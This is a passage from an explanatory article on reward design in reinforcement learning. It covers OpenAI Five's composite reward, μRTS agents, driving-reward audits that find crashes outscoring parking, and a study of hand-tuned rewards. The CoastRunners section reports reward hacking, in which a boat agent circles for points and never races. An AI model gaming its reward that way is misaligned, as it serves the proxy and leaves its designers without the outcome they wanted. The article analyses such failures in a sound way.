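| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | That hero |
| Each unit of gold spent without using the courier | 0.0006 | That hero |
| Each point of experience gained | 0.002 | That hero |
| Regaining full health from zero (the same is lost on the way down) | 2 | That hero |
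| Regaining full mana, the energy for spells (likewise) | 0.75 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep | −0.16 | That hero |
| Killing a friendly creep before the enemy can | 0.15 | That hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | That hero |

The developers subtracted some points for killing enemies to correct for double counting, since a kill already brings a lot of gold and experience. After this penalty, the killing blow on a creep earns a total of about 0.4.

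OpenAI Five's reward has no term for finishing quickly, and the resource in it most like Toubman's missiles is mana. A hero loses points when it casts spells and regains them as its mana refills, so the reward discourages waste without making the agent hoard. OpenAI Five used its resources more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity.

Three adjustments come on top of the table. First, heroes share their points. If τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers call team spirit, then

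hero's reward = (1 − τ) · own points + τ · team average

At a team spirit of τ = 0, each hero receives only its own points, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same number. The developers cared about the result at τ = 1, but they started at 0.3 because a hero learns the basics faster when its points depend mostly on its own actions. In short test runs, a team spirit of 0 worked best at first, and 0.5 overtook it as the agents improved.

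Second, the developers subtract the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. The table has no penalty for losing, but the subtraction creates one, because the winners' 5 points become −5 for the losers. OpenAI (2018) explained in an earlier post on the project that the subtraction was meant to keep agents from finding "positive-sum situations". Two teams that left each other alone and gathered gold could otherwise both earn high returns. The subtraction cancels out equal gains and makes stopping the enemy from earning gold worth as much as earning it.

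Third, every reward except the one for winning shrinks as the game goes on:

points after t minutes = points in the table × 0.6^(t/10)

A reward falls to 60% of its value in the table after 10 minutes, 36% after 20, and 10% after 45. Berner and colleagues added this decay because heroes become much stronger during a game and so collect far more points later, which would otherwise have concentrated training on the late game at the expense of the opening.

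The decay also makes the win worth more relative to everything else. In the table, a barracks is worth more than the win, but after 20 minutes it is worth only 2.2 points, compared with 5 for the win. With full team spirit, 1,000 gold for one hero gives each teammate 1.2 points at the start of the game, so about 4,200 gold equals a win. After 30 minutes, a win equals about 19,300 gold.

### How far the agent got on wins alone

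Berner and colleagues also ran a small-scale experiment in which the agent's reward depended only on winning or losing. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of the time. The agent reached 155, compared with about 100 for a program the developers had scripted by hand, which could beat beginners but not amateurs.

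The result surprised the researchers, though the win-only agent needed far more practice than the full-reward agent to reach the same level. It coordinated its fights well near the end of the game but played the opening less effectively. This fits the difficulty of learning from a sparse reward, since the opening is furthest from the win, the only event that earns a reward.

The comparison did not fully isolate the effect of the reward function, because the win-only run also discounted future rewards much less. Its time horizon was an hour, so a win 45 minutes away kept nearly half its value. The full-reward run had a horizon of about three minutes, which reduced the same win to less than a millionth of its value. The intermediate points must therefore have provided nearly all of that run's learning signal in the opening.

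OpenAI had found something similar in an earlier one-on-one version of the game. An agent that learned only from wins and losses trained about ten times more slowly and reached a TrueSkill of 70, compared with 90 for the best agent trained with the full reward. The extra terms saved a great deal of computing, but they were not essential for good play, since OpenAI described 70 as the level of semi-professionals.

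Other evidence suggests that extra reward terms matter more when wins are rare. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) compared a handmade reward with a win-or-loss signal in StarCraft II. Both gave good results against an easy computer opponent, but the win-or-loss signal did relatively poorly at a high difficulty level.

None of these experiments shows whether an agent rewarded only for winning would have matched OpenAI Five after the full ten months of training. Berner and colleagues call the extra signals important for successful training, but they did not repeat the whole project without them because each run was expensive.

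Even in this successful case, the composite reward was an imperfect proxy for the win rate. While debugging, a developer replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Its total composite reward hardly changed, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never found the improvement.

The penalty for being in the wrong part of the map is another weak point. The developers added it after noticing that all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane, one of the three paths between the bases. This earned more in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. At 0.15 points per second, a minute in the wrong lane subtracts 9 points before decay and sharing, almost twice the value of a win. The developers later trained without these lane assignments and found that they had helped little.

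### Gym-μRTS: five combat units against a lost game

*Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) used a similar reward with much less compute, training an agent on a single machine in about 60 hours. The agent plays μRTS, a simple strategy game in which each side harvests resources, builds workers and barracks, and tries to destroy the other.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Win, draw, loss | +10, 0, −10 |
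| Producing a combat unit | +4 |
| Harvesting one resource | +1 |
| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Issuing a valid attack | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |

Huang and colleagues say they picked these weights "by hand with very little tuning". A win earns 20 points more than a loss, and building five extra combat units also earns 20 points. All else being equal, an agent that loses therefore earns the same total as one that wins but builds five fewer combat units.

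Discounting makes the reward favour building units over winning even more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference between winning and losing 160 steps from now is worth 4 points today, the same as producing one combat unit immediately. Building units usually helps to win, but when the two aims conflict, the reward often favours the units.

Huang and colleagues warn that an agent can gain more from other good behaviour than from winning, and note that the same is true of OpenAI Five. They avoided a very large reward for winning because, in their informal experience, large numbers can make these algorithms learn worse. Shrinking the other terms instead would have weakened the signal that an unskilled agent learns from.

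To see whether the problem arose in practice, they trained each version of the agent four times from different random starting points and tracked both the composite return and the match result. The four runs usually ended with nearly the same composite return, but their match results could differ drastically. Someone looking only at the return would have considered the runs equally good.

Two methods of controlling the units also won about equally often, although one earned a much higher composite return. That method, Gridnet, chose actions for the whole map at once, while the other chose an action for each unit in turn. Gridnet earned its higher return by building more barracks and combat units and harvesting more effectively. It learned to harvest with three workers, which the researchers had not seen any existing program do.

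The final agent still won 91% of its games against a pool of 13 programs, most of them entrants in past μRTS competitions, and outperformed all of them on the single map it had trained on. But Huang and colleagues chose which training runs to evaluate by their win-or-loss results. The 91% therefore reflects both the composite reward and selection based on the true objective, and an average run would probably have done worse.

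The agent had the most trouble with a program called Droplet, which tends to destroy the agent's first barracks. The agent then keeps trying to build another until it runs out of resources. Huang and colleagues attribute this to inexperience, as few other opponents attack this way. The agent also earns 4 points for each combat unit its barracks produce, which may contribute to the behavior, but nobody has tested this.

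In an earlier experiment on the same game, Huang and Ontañón (2020) made the win worth even less. In *Action Guidance*, they trained an agent with 5 points for a win and 7 for each combat unit, against an opponent that acted largely at random. The agent learned to build workers, barracks and combat units and to attack, but in the game they present as typical, it still had not won after 6,000 time steps.

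The comparison used a main agent that learned only from the result of the match. Early in training, a second agent with the composite reward chose 95% of the actions, and the main agent learned from what happened. The second agent's share then fell, in most versions to zero. The main agent therefore benefited from the extra terms without receiving points for them. In the corresponding example, it was about to win at step 440. Its reward had no speed term either, so discounting probably explains why it was so fast.

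By 2021 the win was worth 10 points and a combat unit 4, a clear improvement on the earlier 5 and 7. Other projects then adopted the new weights. *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023) kept its rewards as close as possible to those of Huang and colleagues, including the +10 and −10. Weights that researchers picked by hand with little tuning can thus become a default for others.

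### CoastRunners: a race with no points for finishing

Many games already have a score, and using it as the reward saves a designer from choosing any weights. The best-known warning against this comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course.

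OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but its average score was still 20% higher than human players' and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

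The agent learned to do very well on the reward it was given, which makes this a clear case of reward hacking. More training would not have helped, unlike in the case of the wolf that ran into rocks.

Accounts of this example differ on where the points came from. DeepMind (2020) describes them as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. In OpenAI's own account, they are the game's score. The difference matters because the designers of OpenAI Five and Gym-μRTS rewarded winning and then added other terms. The CoastRunners reward left out finishing entirely, so the problem was not a misjudgment of how much finishing should count relative to the targets.

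A milder version of the same problem appeared in StarCraft II. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* reports that the game's built-in score did not always rise with the win rate, especially against easy opponents. An agent trying to raise its score could ignore the enemy base and miss its best chance to win.

### What kept OpenAI Five from going in circles

The size of the win term can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI Five received only 5 points for a win, less than the table gives for a barracks. CoastRunners had no win term at all. If human players averaged 100 points, and the agent therefore averaged 120, a bonus of more than 20 points for finishing would have made an average human race score higher than circling in the lagoon. That bonus would only be enough for races of the length that OpenAI used. The longer the agent can keep circling, the larger the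 bonus has to be, and without a time limit or discounting, no bonus is large enough.

Repeatable points therefore look like the more important difference. The three targets in the lagoon kept reappearing, and each hit earned full points. In Dota 2, a team earns points for destroying a given tower or barracks only once, and doing so brings the team closer to the enemy ancient. Teams can repeatedly earn gold and experience from creeps, but the reward rules limit their value. If both teams gather gold at the same rate, the subtraction cancels out their gains, so prolonging a peaceful game earns no reward.

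A team that is far ahead could still gain by delaying its victory and gathering more gold than its opponent, but the decay reduces this incentive. With a factor of 0.6 every ten minutes, even an endless, steady stream of points would be worth only as much as 19.6 minutes at the opening rate. A hero's income grows during the game, so the real limit is higher, but waiting still becomes less and less attractive compared with the 5 points for winning.

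Gym-μRTS falls somewhere in between, leaving an agent some room to collect points instead of winning. Attacks and harvested resources earn points every time, and Huang and colleagues did not subtract the opponent's points or reduce the rewards over time. But training games ended after 2,000 ticks of the game clock, and building combat units uses up resources. The remaining room to collect points fits the gap they measured between the composite return and the game results.

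The developers of both strategy agents also kept checking the win rate. For OpenAI Five, a separate set of computers constantly played the newest version against reference agents of known skill and updated its TrueSkill rating about every two hours. The developers gave the agent control of new kinds of actions gradually, and if its rating fell, they went back and tried more slowly. If the agent had begun to gather gold instead of winning, they would have seen the effect in these ratings within hours. The equivalent check in CoastRunners would have been to record how often the boat finished.

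Most of this explanation is inference. The sources document the weights, the subtraction, the decay and the checks, but no experiment tested whether OpenAI Five would start to farm points without one of them. OpenAI introduced the subtraction to prevent a related problem. The decay had a different purpose, and its effect on endless farming follows from the formula but was not tested. The best direct evidence is the μRTS work, which measured both the composite return and the win rate and found that they diverged.

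### Game-playing agents since 2025

Recent work has not settled whether to keep such terms. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent for the online strategy game Generals.io that keeps them in potential-based form, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The added reward encourages the agent to build a material advantage and avoid unnecessary risks. The agent won 71.9% of its games against one that had learned from self-play without this reward. Shaping can therefore still raise the win rate considerably, even when an agent has first learned by imitation, as this one had. For μRTS, *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) likewise notes that agents often need intermediate rewards to get started.

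Wang and Soatto came to the opposite conclusion in *MiniHedgemony*, a 2025 Stanford course project. They built a simplified version of a defence-planning game in which two sides allocate limited resources over 20 turns. They trained agents on the game's own scoring rules, then tried adding either a heavier penalty for bad outcomes or a penalty for the agent's actions, which works much like a resource term.

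With the game's own rules, later versions of the agents consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. With either addition, the agents became passive and let more games run out of time. In some of these runs, both sides learned to preserve their scores instead of trying to win. Wang and Soatto think the game already rewards caution, so the new terms counted it twice. OpenAI Five's developers had corrected for the same kind of overlap when they subtracted points for kills.

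Wang and Soatto do not give the weights of the two additions, so the penalty for acting may have been too high. But their result shows a limit of subtracting the opponent's reward. If each action loses a point, two passive sides are both better off than two active ones. Subtraction would remove that shared gain, but each side would still save a point whenever it did nothing.

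## Self-driving cars: the price a reward puts on a crash

A mistake in the reward can make an agent lose a game by gathering gold instead of trying to win. A similar mistake in the reward for a self-driving car can produce a policy that crashes far too often. Knox and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They reconstructed ten of the reward functions in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. For nine of these, they could calculate the total reward for a good drive, a crash and not driving at all.

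### Wanted outcomes and hints about behaviour

The standard textbooks advise designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve, not how they think it should behave. Knox and colleagues explain why this difference matters when the terms of a reward compete. Suppose a reward penalises both fuel use and collisions. The fuel penalty discourages hard acceleration, even in the rare case where accelerating would avoid a crash. With the right weights this does almost no harm, because the collision penalty far outweighs the fuel penalty. The designer is then better off when the agent gives up a little of one outcome to get more of another.

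A hint has no right weight in this sense. Four of the papers penalised the car for straying from the centre of its lane or track. Nobody wants a centred car for its own sake, so an agent that gives up safety or time to stay centred has made a bad trade. Lowering the weight only makes these bad trades rarer.

Knox and colleagues found hints in 13 of the 19 rewards, and arguably in two more. One reward penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Another gave a bonus for overtaking. Eight of the ten closely reviewed papers used hints, but none separated them from the rest of the reward or discussed a safeguard such as potential-based shaping. Only one discussed the harm hints can do, reporting that its racing cars did not follow the best path, partly because the reward kept them near the middle of the track.

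A designer can legitimately trade travel time against fuel, because a passenger benefits from arriving sooner and an owner benefits from buying less fuel. But the reward terms have to measure these outcomes. A penalty for every time step until arrival measures time. Several of the papers instead rewarded speed at every step, and speed added up over equal time steps gives distance. For example, one reward gave a point per km/h every tenth of a second. A 1 km route then earns 36,000 points at either 60 km/h or 30 km/h, because the slower drive has twice as many steps. Without discounting, the car earns no extra points by arriving early, and it earns more by taking a detour. None of the ten rewards had a term for fuel.

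Progress is also hard to score. A natural measure is the share of the route covered, but by that measure a car that always stops halfway does as well on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second car for their own commutes.

They suggest expressing all outcomes in money so that they can be weighed against each other. Government agencies already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death costs $11.60. A driving style that adds that much risk to each trip, but saves 50 cents' worth of time and 10 cents of fuel, loses $11 per trip.

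### A crash halfway against a parked car

People find it hard to give a drive a score, but they can often say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues therefore tested each reward on a pair that nearly everyone would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it never leaves its parking space. A sound reward should give the parked car the higher return.

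They could run this test on nine of the ten rewards, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, used a reward that gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points per unit of collision damage, which Knox and colleagues describe as running from 0 to 1. Wrecking the car therefore cancelled only 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a 1 km route, they estimate a return of 501 for the crash and 0 for staying parked. In another paper, a collision subtracted 10 points while driving at the ideal speed added 5 points every tenth of a second, so a fifth of a second of driving offset the crash.

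In CARLA's case, a crash brought the explicit penalty and also ended the episode, so the car lost the points for the remaining 500 metres. A completed drive returned 1,003, so an agent that can finish the route safely still scores higher by doing so. But if it can't, staying parked scores no better than driving until it crashes.

### From returns to kilometres per collision

Two rewards passed the test, which shows only that they scored a crash below staying parked. To find out how far below, Knox and colleagues calculated how reliable a car must be before driving earns more than parking. Suppose a share p of its drives succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway. Driving and parking earn the same average return when

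G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the return of each kind of drive. Solving for p gives the indifference point:

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

A car that succeeds more often than this earns more by driving. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful drives for every crash, and the crashed drive adds half a route, so

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

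In an invented example, a successful drive returns 100, a parked car 0 and a crash −400. Driving and parking then have the same expected return when the probability of success is p = 400/500 = 0.8, or four successful drives for every crash. On a 1 km route, that is one collision every 4.5 km, if crashes happen halfway along the route on average. A car that crashes every 5 km would therefore earn more by driving than by staying parked, even though the crash penalty is four times the reward for arriving.

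One of the two papers that passed studied junction crossing and used a reward of +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until the 20-second limit. Crossing and waiting therefore have equal expected returns when the probability of success is 0.835. Since the route is about 20 metres long, this comes to one collision every 110 metres. Without the time penalty, the figure would be 210 metres. The time penalty is small beside the collision penalty, but it nearly halves the safety that the reward requires because it lowers the return for waiting.

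The other paper, *LeTS-Drive* (2019), had the strictest reward of the nine. It gave no reward for arriving, subtracted about a point per second and penalised collisions more heavily at higher speeds. A successful drive scored about −31, waiting out the two-minute limit −120 and a crash about −2,340. Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed, but their final result matches the full penalty. On a 40-metre route, the indifference point of 0.962 is equivalent to 1.02 km per collision.

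This result also depends on how long the car might have to wait. With a limit of ten minutes instead of two, the same reward would require only 0.14 km per collision, and after about 39 minutes the penalty for waiting would exceed the penalty for crashing. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the same problem, in which a car stuck behind an obstacle may get a higher reward by hitting it than by continuing to collect time penalties.

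### The comparison with a drunk teenager

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 travel per collision. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than these drivers manage. Under *LeTS-Drive*'s reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as they do and still score as well as a parked car.

The estimate is rough. They took the rate of police-reported crashes for drivers of that age and multiplied it by 37, another study's figure for the extra risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. Police reports leave out many minor collisions, while a simulator may count every contact. The returns also depend on assumptions, such as a 1 km route wherever a paper gave no length. The two rewards that passed the first test were for routes of 20 and 40 metres through junctions and crowds, where people also have more collisions per kilometre than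 on an open road. Still, the gap is so large that even a hundredfold error would not close it.

One of the nine papers should not count against the field because it covers cars trained in a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody. Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards don't apply to it. Excluding that paper, six of the remaining eight rewards fail the first test.

The multiple of 2,000 implies that their drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km per collision. To require the same distance per collision in the invented example, the designer would have to lower the crash return from −400 to about −200,000.

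An indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash, because an agent that can avoid collisions without losing much time will do so under almost any penalty. The indifference point matters when driving safely would take much longer, for example when the car could wait for a gap in traffic or try to squeeze through.

### Why designers kept the penalty low

Designers keep crash penalties low because an unskilled agent can learn to stay parked when the penalty is high. With a crash return of −400, an agent has to complete 80% of its drives before driving brings more reward than staying parked. The required success rate is 9% with a crash return of −10 and 99.95% with one of −200,000.

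*DriveMind* (2025) provides some evidence for this worry. It compares several older rewards and reports that an agent with only a collision penalty ended up driving at close to zero speed. That agent had no reward for making progress, so we can learn little from it about how heavy a penalty can safely be. Another reward in the comparison is more relevant. It produced comfortable but often overly cautious driving because its large safety penalties outweighed its other terms.

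Knox and colleagues accept that the problem is real, but they don't think it justifies a permanently low penalty. The true reward describes the task, which stays the same however badly the agent drives. They suggest either starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or writing the reward with the true crash penalty but lowering it early in training and raising it back as the agent improves. In the invented example, the penalty could start at 10 and grow to 200,000. The lower penalty would then help with training without changing which policy is finally best.

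They did not test this schedule. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) uses a similarly structured reward that multiplies fixed weights, including the collision weight, by factors that change during training.

### Tuning by hand, and the other checks

Eight groups of researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had used the kind of trial and error that Hayes and colleagues criticise, adjusting a weighted sum by hand until they were satisfied with how the agent drove.

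One objection to this practice is that it fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. Designers probably train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and the agent may then find behaviour that never appeared in the shorter trials. A comparison between algorithms will also favour the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues do not object when designers tune hints kept separate from the true reward, or change the reward because watching the agent has taught them something about what good driving is. They knew of no research on the consequences of tuning by hand, but experiments on it followed.

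Trial-and-error design is one of eight warning signs on their checklist. The hints, the preference test and the indifference point make up the first three. The others are:

- **Loopholes.** If a trained agent keeps doing something undesirable, the designer should compare the return of that drive with the return of the same drive without the bad behaviour.
- **Missing outcomes.** A reward that omits passenger comfort allows the agent to brake and swerve as hard as it likes.
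- **Double counting.** A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both charge for the same dent.
- **Incomplete descriptions.** Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers' reward functions. They suspect that trial and error had removed any, which is a point in favour of that method.

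### Driving rewards since 2024

The 2021 findings cover an early period of this research, but weighted sums have remained common. Of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed in 2024, 13 used a simple sum of terms and nine used hand-tuned weights. The simple sums have exchange rates too, set by the size of each bonus and penalty. The reviewers also found that fuel and other running costs were consistently missing. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still adds together rewards for distance and speed, a penalty for leaving the lane centre, and a final bonus or penalty.

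Two studies complicate the case against such sums. *Driving is a Game* (2025) found that changing the weights had only a minor effect on performance, while removing whole terms clearly lowered it. This suggests that some rewards work over a fairly wide range of weights, at least on that benchmark. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added a term for collision risk, which is as much a hint to the agent as a measure of an outcome. In dense traffic, the collision rate fell from about 62% with two simpler rewards to 38.8%. A hint can therefore make driving safer, although an agent that crashes in more than a third of its runs is still far too unsafe for real roads.

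In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) break most clearly with the older approach. They reward the agent for the percentage of the route it completes, up to a total of 100, and multiply this by factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point. The reward has no time term because they rely on discounting to make the agent hurry.

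Jaeger and colleagues compared this with the reward of Roach, an earlier driving agent, which adds terms for the desired speed, position and heading. Some Roach agents learned to wait at green lights. Agents received the full reward for speed while standing still at a red light, and lights in CARLA are red most of the time, so they could collect more reward by letting the green phase pass. Many agents eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but they still slowed down as they approached one.

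Which reward did better depended on the mini-batch size, the number of samples used in each update of the agent's network. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

| Reward | Score at mini-batch size 256 | Score at mini-batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum of terms) | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch size, the Roach agents often got stuck not driving, since a stationary car keeps a good position and heading. Larger batches matter because they let designers use many simulators at once. With 30 times as much data and several other changes, CaRL reached a score of 64.

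CaRL nevertheless fails the preference test of 2021, because its reward gives 50 − 1 = 49 points for a crash halfway along the route and 0 for staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues chose the small penalty so that an agent early in training would not lose points by starting to drive. They argue that the best possible policy is the same under their reward as under the driving score, which is true for a car that never needs to crash. A car that does crash loses the 1-point penalty plus the points for the rest of the route, which is about 51 points at the halfway mark and little more than 1 point just before the destination.

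*Beyond Policy Support* (October 2026) also multiplies progress by quality factors. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A collision replaces the return for the whole stretch with −5 but doesn't affect the reward for earlier progress.

Other recent work relies on self-play, in which many copies of the agent drive among one another. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses a reward with only three terms: +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and −1 for leaving the road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw most of the weights at random for each car and give them to the policy as an input. Some simulated drivers then put avoiding collisions above everything else and others largely ignore collisions, which exposes the agent to varied traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026)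 notes that random weights shift designers' effort from shaping the reward to searching for a good distribution.

Several of these rewards are simple enough for the 2021 calculation. The table also includes *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), which adds 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The figures leave out discounting and smaller terms for speed and progress. The figures for Sisask and colleagues assume the heaviest collision weight, a speed of 10 metres per second and a trip of eight waypoints.

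| Reward | Success | Crash halfway | Parked | Routes driven per collision at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 100 | 49 | 0 | None: driving always pays |
| *Human-like autonomy* | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sisask and colleagues | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, hitting a pedestrian | 25 | −15 | 0 | 1.1 |

*LeTS-Drive*'s reward required about 26 routes per collision, so on this measure the newer rewards are no stricter than the ones Knox and colleagues criticised. But the reward may not be the only restraint on these cars, since the last paper uses a form of safe reinforcement learning and *Human-like autonomy* also trains on some human driving data.

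The cars have improved a great deal. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion km of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow. Sisask and colleagues, who modelled their reward on that study's, cite its result of more than 3 million simulated km between incidents. This is probably because a well-trained agent can avoid nearly all crashes without giving up much progress, so it seldom faces the trade-off the penalty is meant to govern.

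More training does not correct a penalty that measures the wrong thing. Sisask and colleagues penalised their cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had swerved around the line into the oncoming lane.

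## Thirty experts and 5,196 reward functions in one small task

Adjusting a reward by hand until the agent behaves well is common outside driving research too. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 people at large companies and American universities who had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, 18 had judged it by watching the agent after training, and 15 had started from a reward someone else had written. Only two had scored example runs, as the checks on driving rewards require.

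Booth and colleagues used a small gridworld called Hungry-Thirsty to study what this process does to a reward. They chose it because it has an exact true objective and agents train quickly in it. In one experiment they tested thousands of rewards by computer, and in another they asked 30 people to design a reward.

### A task with four weights

The agent lives on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid with a few walls. Food is in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking works only at the water and ends thirst, which then returns with a probability of 10% at each step.

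Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The best policy is to go and drink when thirsty, and otherwise go to the food and eat.

Every reward in the study consists of four numbers, which Booth and colleagues write as [a, b, c, d]. The agent receives one of them at each step:

- a if it is hungry and thirsty
- b if it is hungry but not thirsty
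- c if it is thirsty but not hungry
- d if it is neither

This composite reward has four terms, each equal to 1 when the agent is in the corresponding situation and 0 otherwise. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is the true score. A designer who sets b higher than a adds a hint that the agent has to drink before it can eat.

### The same rewards under different settings

Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions, taking each number from nine values between −1 and 1. They left out those that obviously made it best to stay at the water. For each reward function, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps its estimates of future reward in a table. They then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates.

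A reward's result was the total true score over all 2,000 training episodes, so a reward that taught the right behaviour slowly also did badly.

A comparison of four algorithms used only 107 reward functions, because training neural networks takes minutes per agent. Participants in the second experiment had written these functions, and each function made the right policy best at least when food and water were close together. The algorithms were Q-learning; DDQN, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network; and PPO and A2C, which both train a network to choose actions directly.

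If a reward were simply good or bad, the ranking of the rewards would stay much the same from one setting to another. Booth and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. It takes every possible pair of rewards and checks whether both settings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The version they used also corrects for ties. The last column below ignores ties and converts τ into the share of pairs on which two settings agree, where chance alone would give 50%.

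| Settings compared | Rewards | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52.0% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56.0% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 55.5% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 56.5% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 49.5% |
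| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48.0% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47.0% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46.0% |

Knowing which of two rewards worked better with PPO therefore didn't help predict which would work better with DDQN. Jaeger and colleagues later found the same problem in driving, where the better of two rewards depended on the mini-batch size.

Part of the disagreement is probably chance. Ten training runs give only a rough average, and rough averages would lower the correlation even between two repeats of the same setting. Booth and colleagues therefore retrained the most extreme cases many more times. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] went through 1,000 new runs with each of two discount factors:

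| Discount factor | Total true score (90% interval) | Steps without hunger per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4,965 to 20,234 | about 6 |
| 0.8 | 86,653 to 101,922 | about 47 |

They do not explain this case, but the reason may be the size of the accumulated penalties. The same policy is best under both discount factors, because the agent can only gain by being neither hungry nor thirsty. But an agent that loses a point at every step has an expected loss of up to 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 5 at a discount factor of 0.8 and 100 at 0.99. A successful meal improves a step by 1.1 points, which is large relative to 5 but small relative to 100, so at 0.99 the agent can easily miss the improvement while its estimates are still falling towards −100.

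The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] produced the largest difference between algorithms. In the original ten runs it scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs the intervals were 94,790 to 182,944 for DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 for A2C. No agent can score below zero, but the A2C interval does because the method used to calculate it is cautious. The difference remained significant, but the DDQN average fell by about 40%, which shows how much chance can affect the average of ten runs.

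Some rewards did hold up. The best one at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In the repeat runs it also did better than the supposed winner at 0.8, and at least as well as the winner at 0.5. It fell behind only at the higher learning rate. This reward gives one value for being hungry and another for not being hungry, so it ranks policies exactly as the true score does. With PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the true score, so the hints that people had added did not help there.

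### Thirty people with an hour each

For the second experiment, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people who had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and train the best agent they could, thinking aloud as they worked. Their notebook plotted the true score during training. Participants received $40, plus $10 if their agent ranked in the top ten.

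All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, but 97% of the participants still shaped their reward, and they tried about four different reward functions on average.

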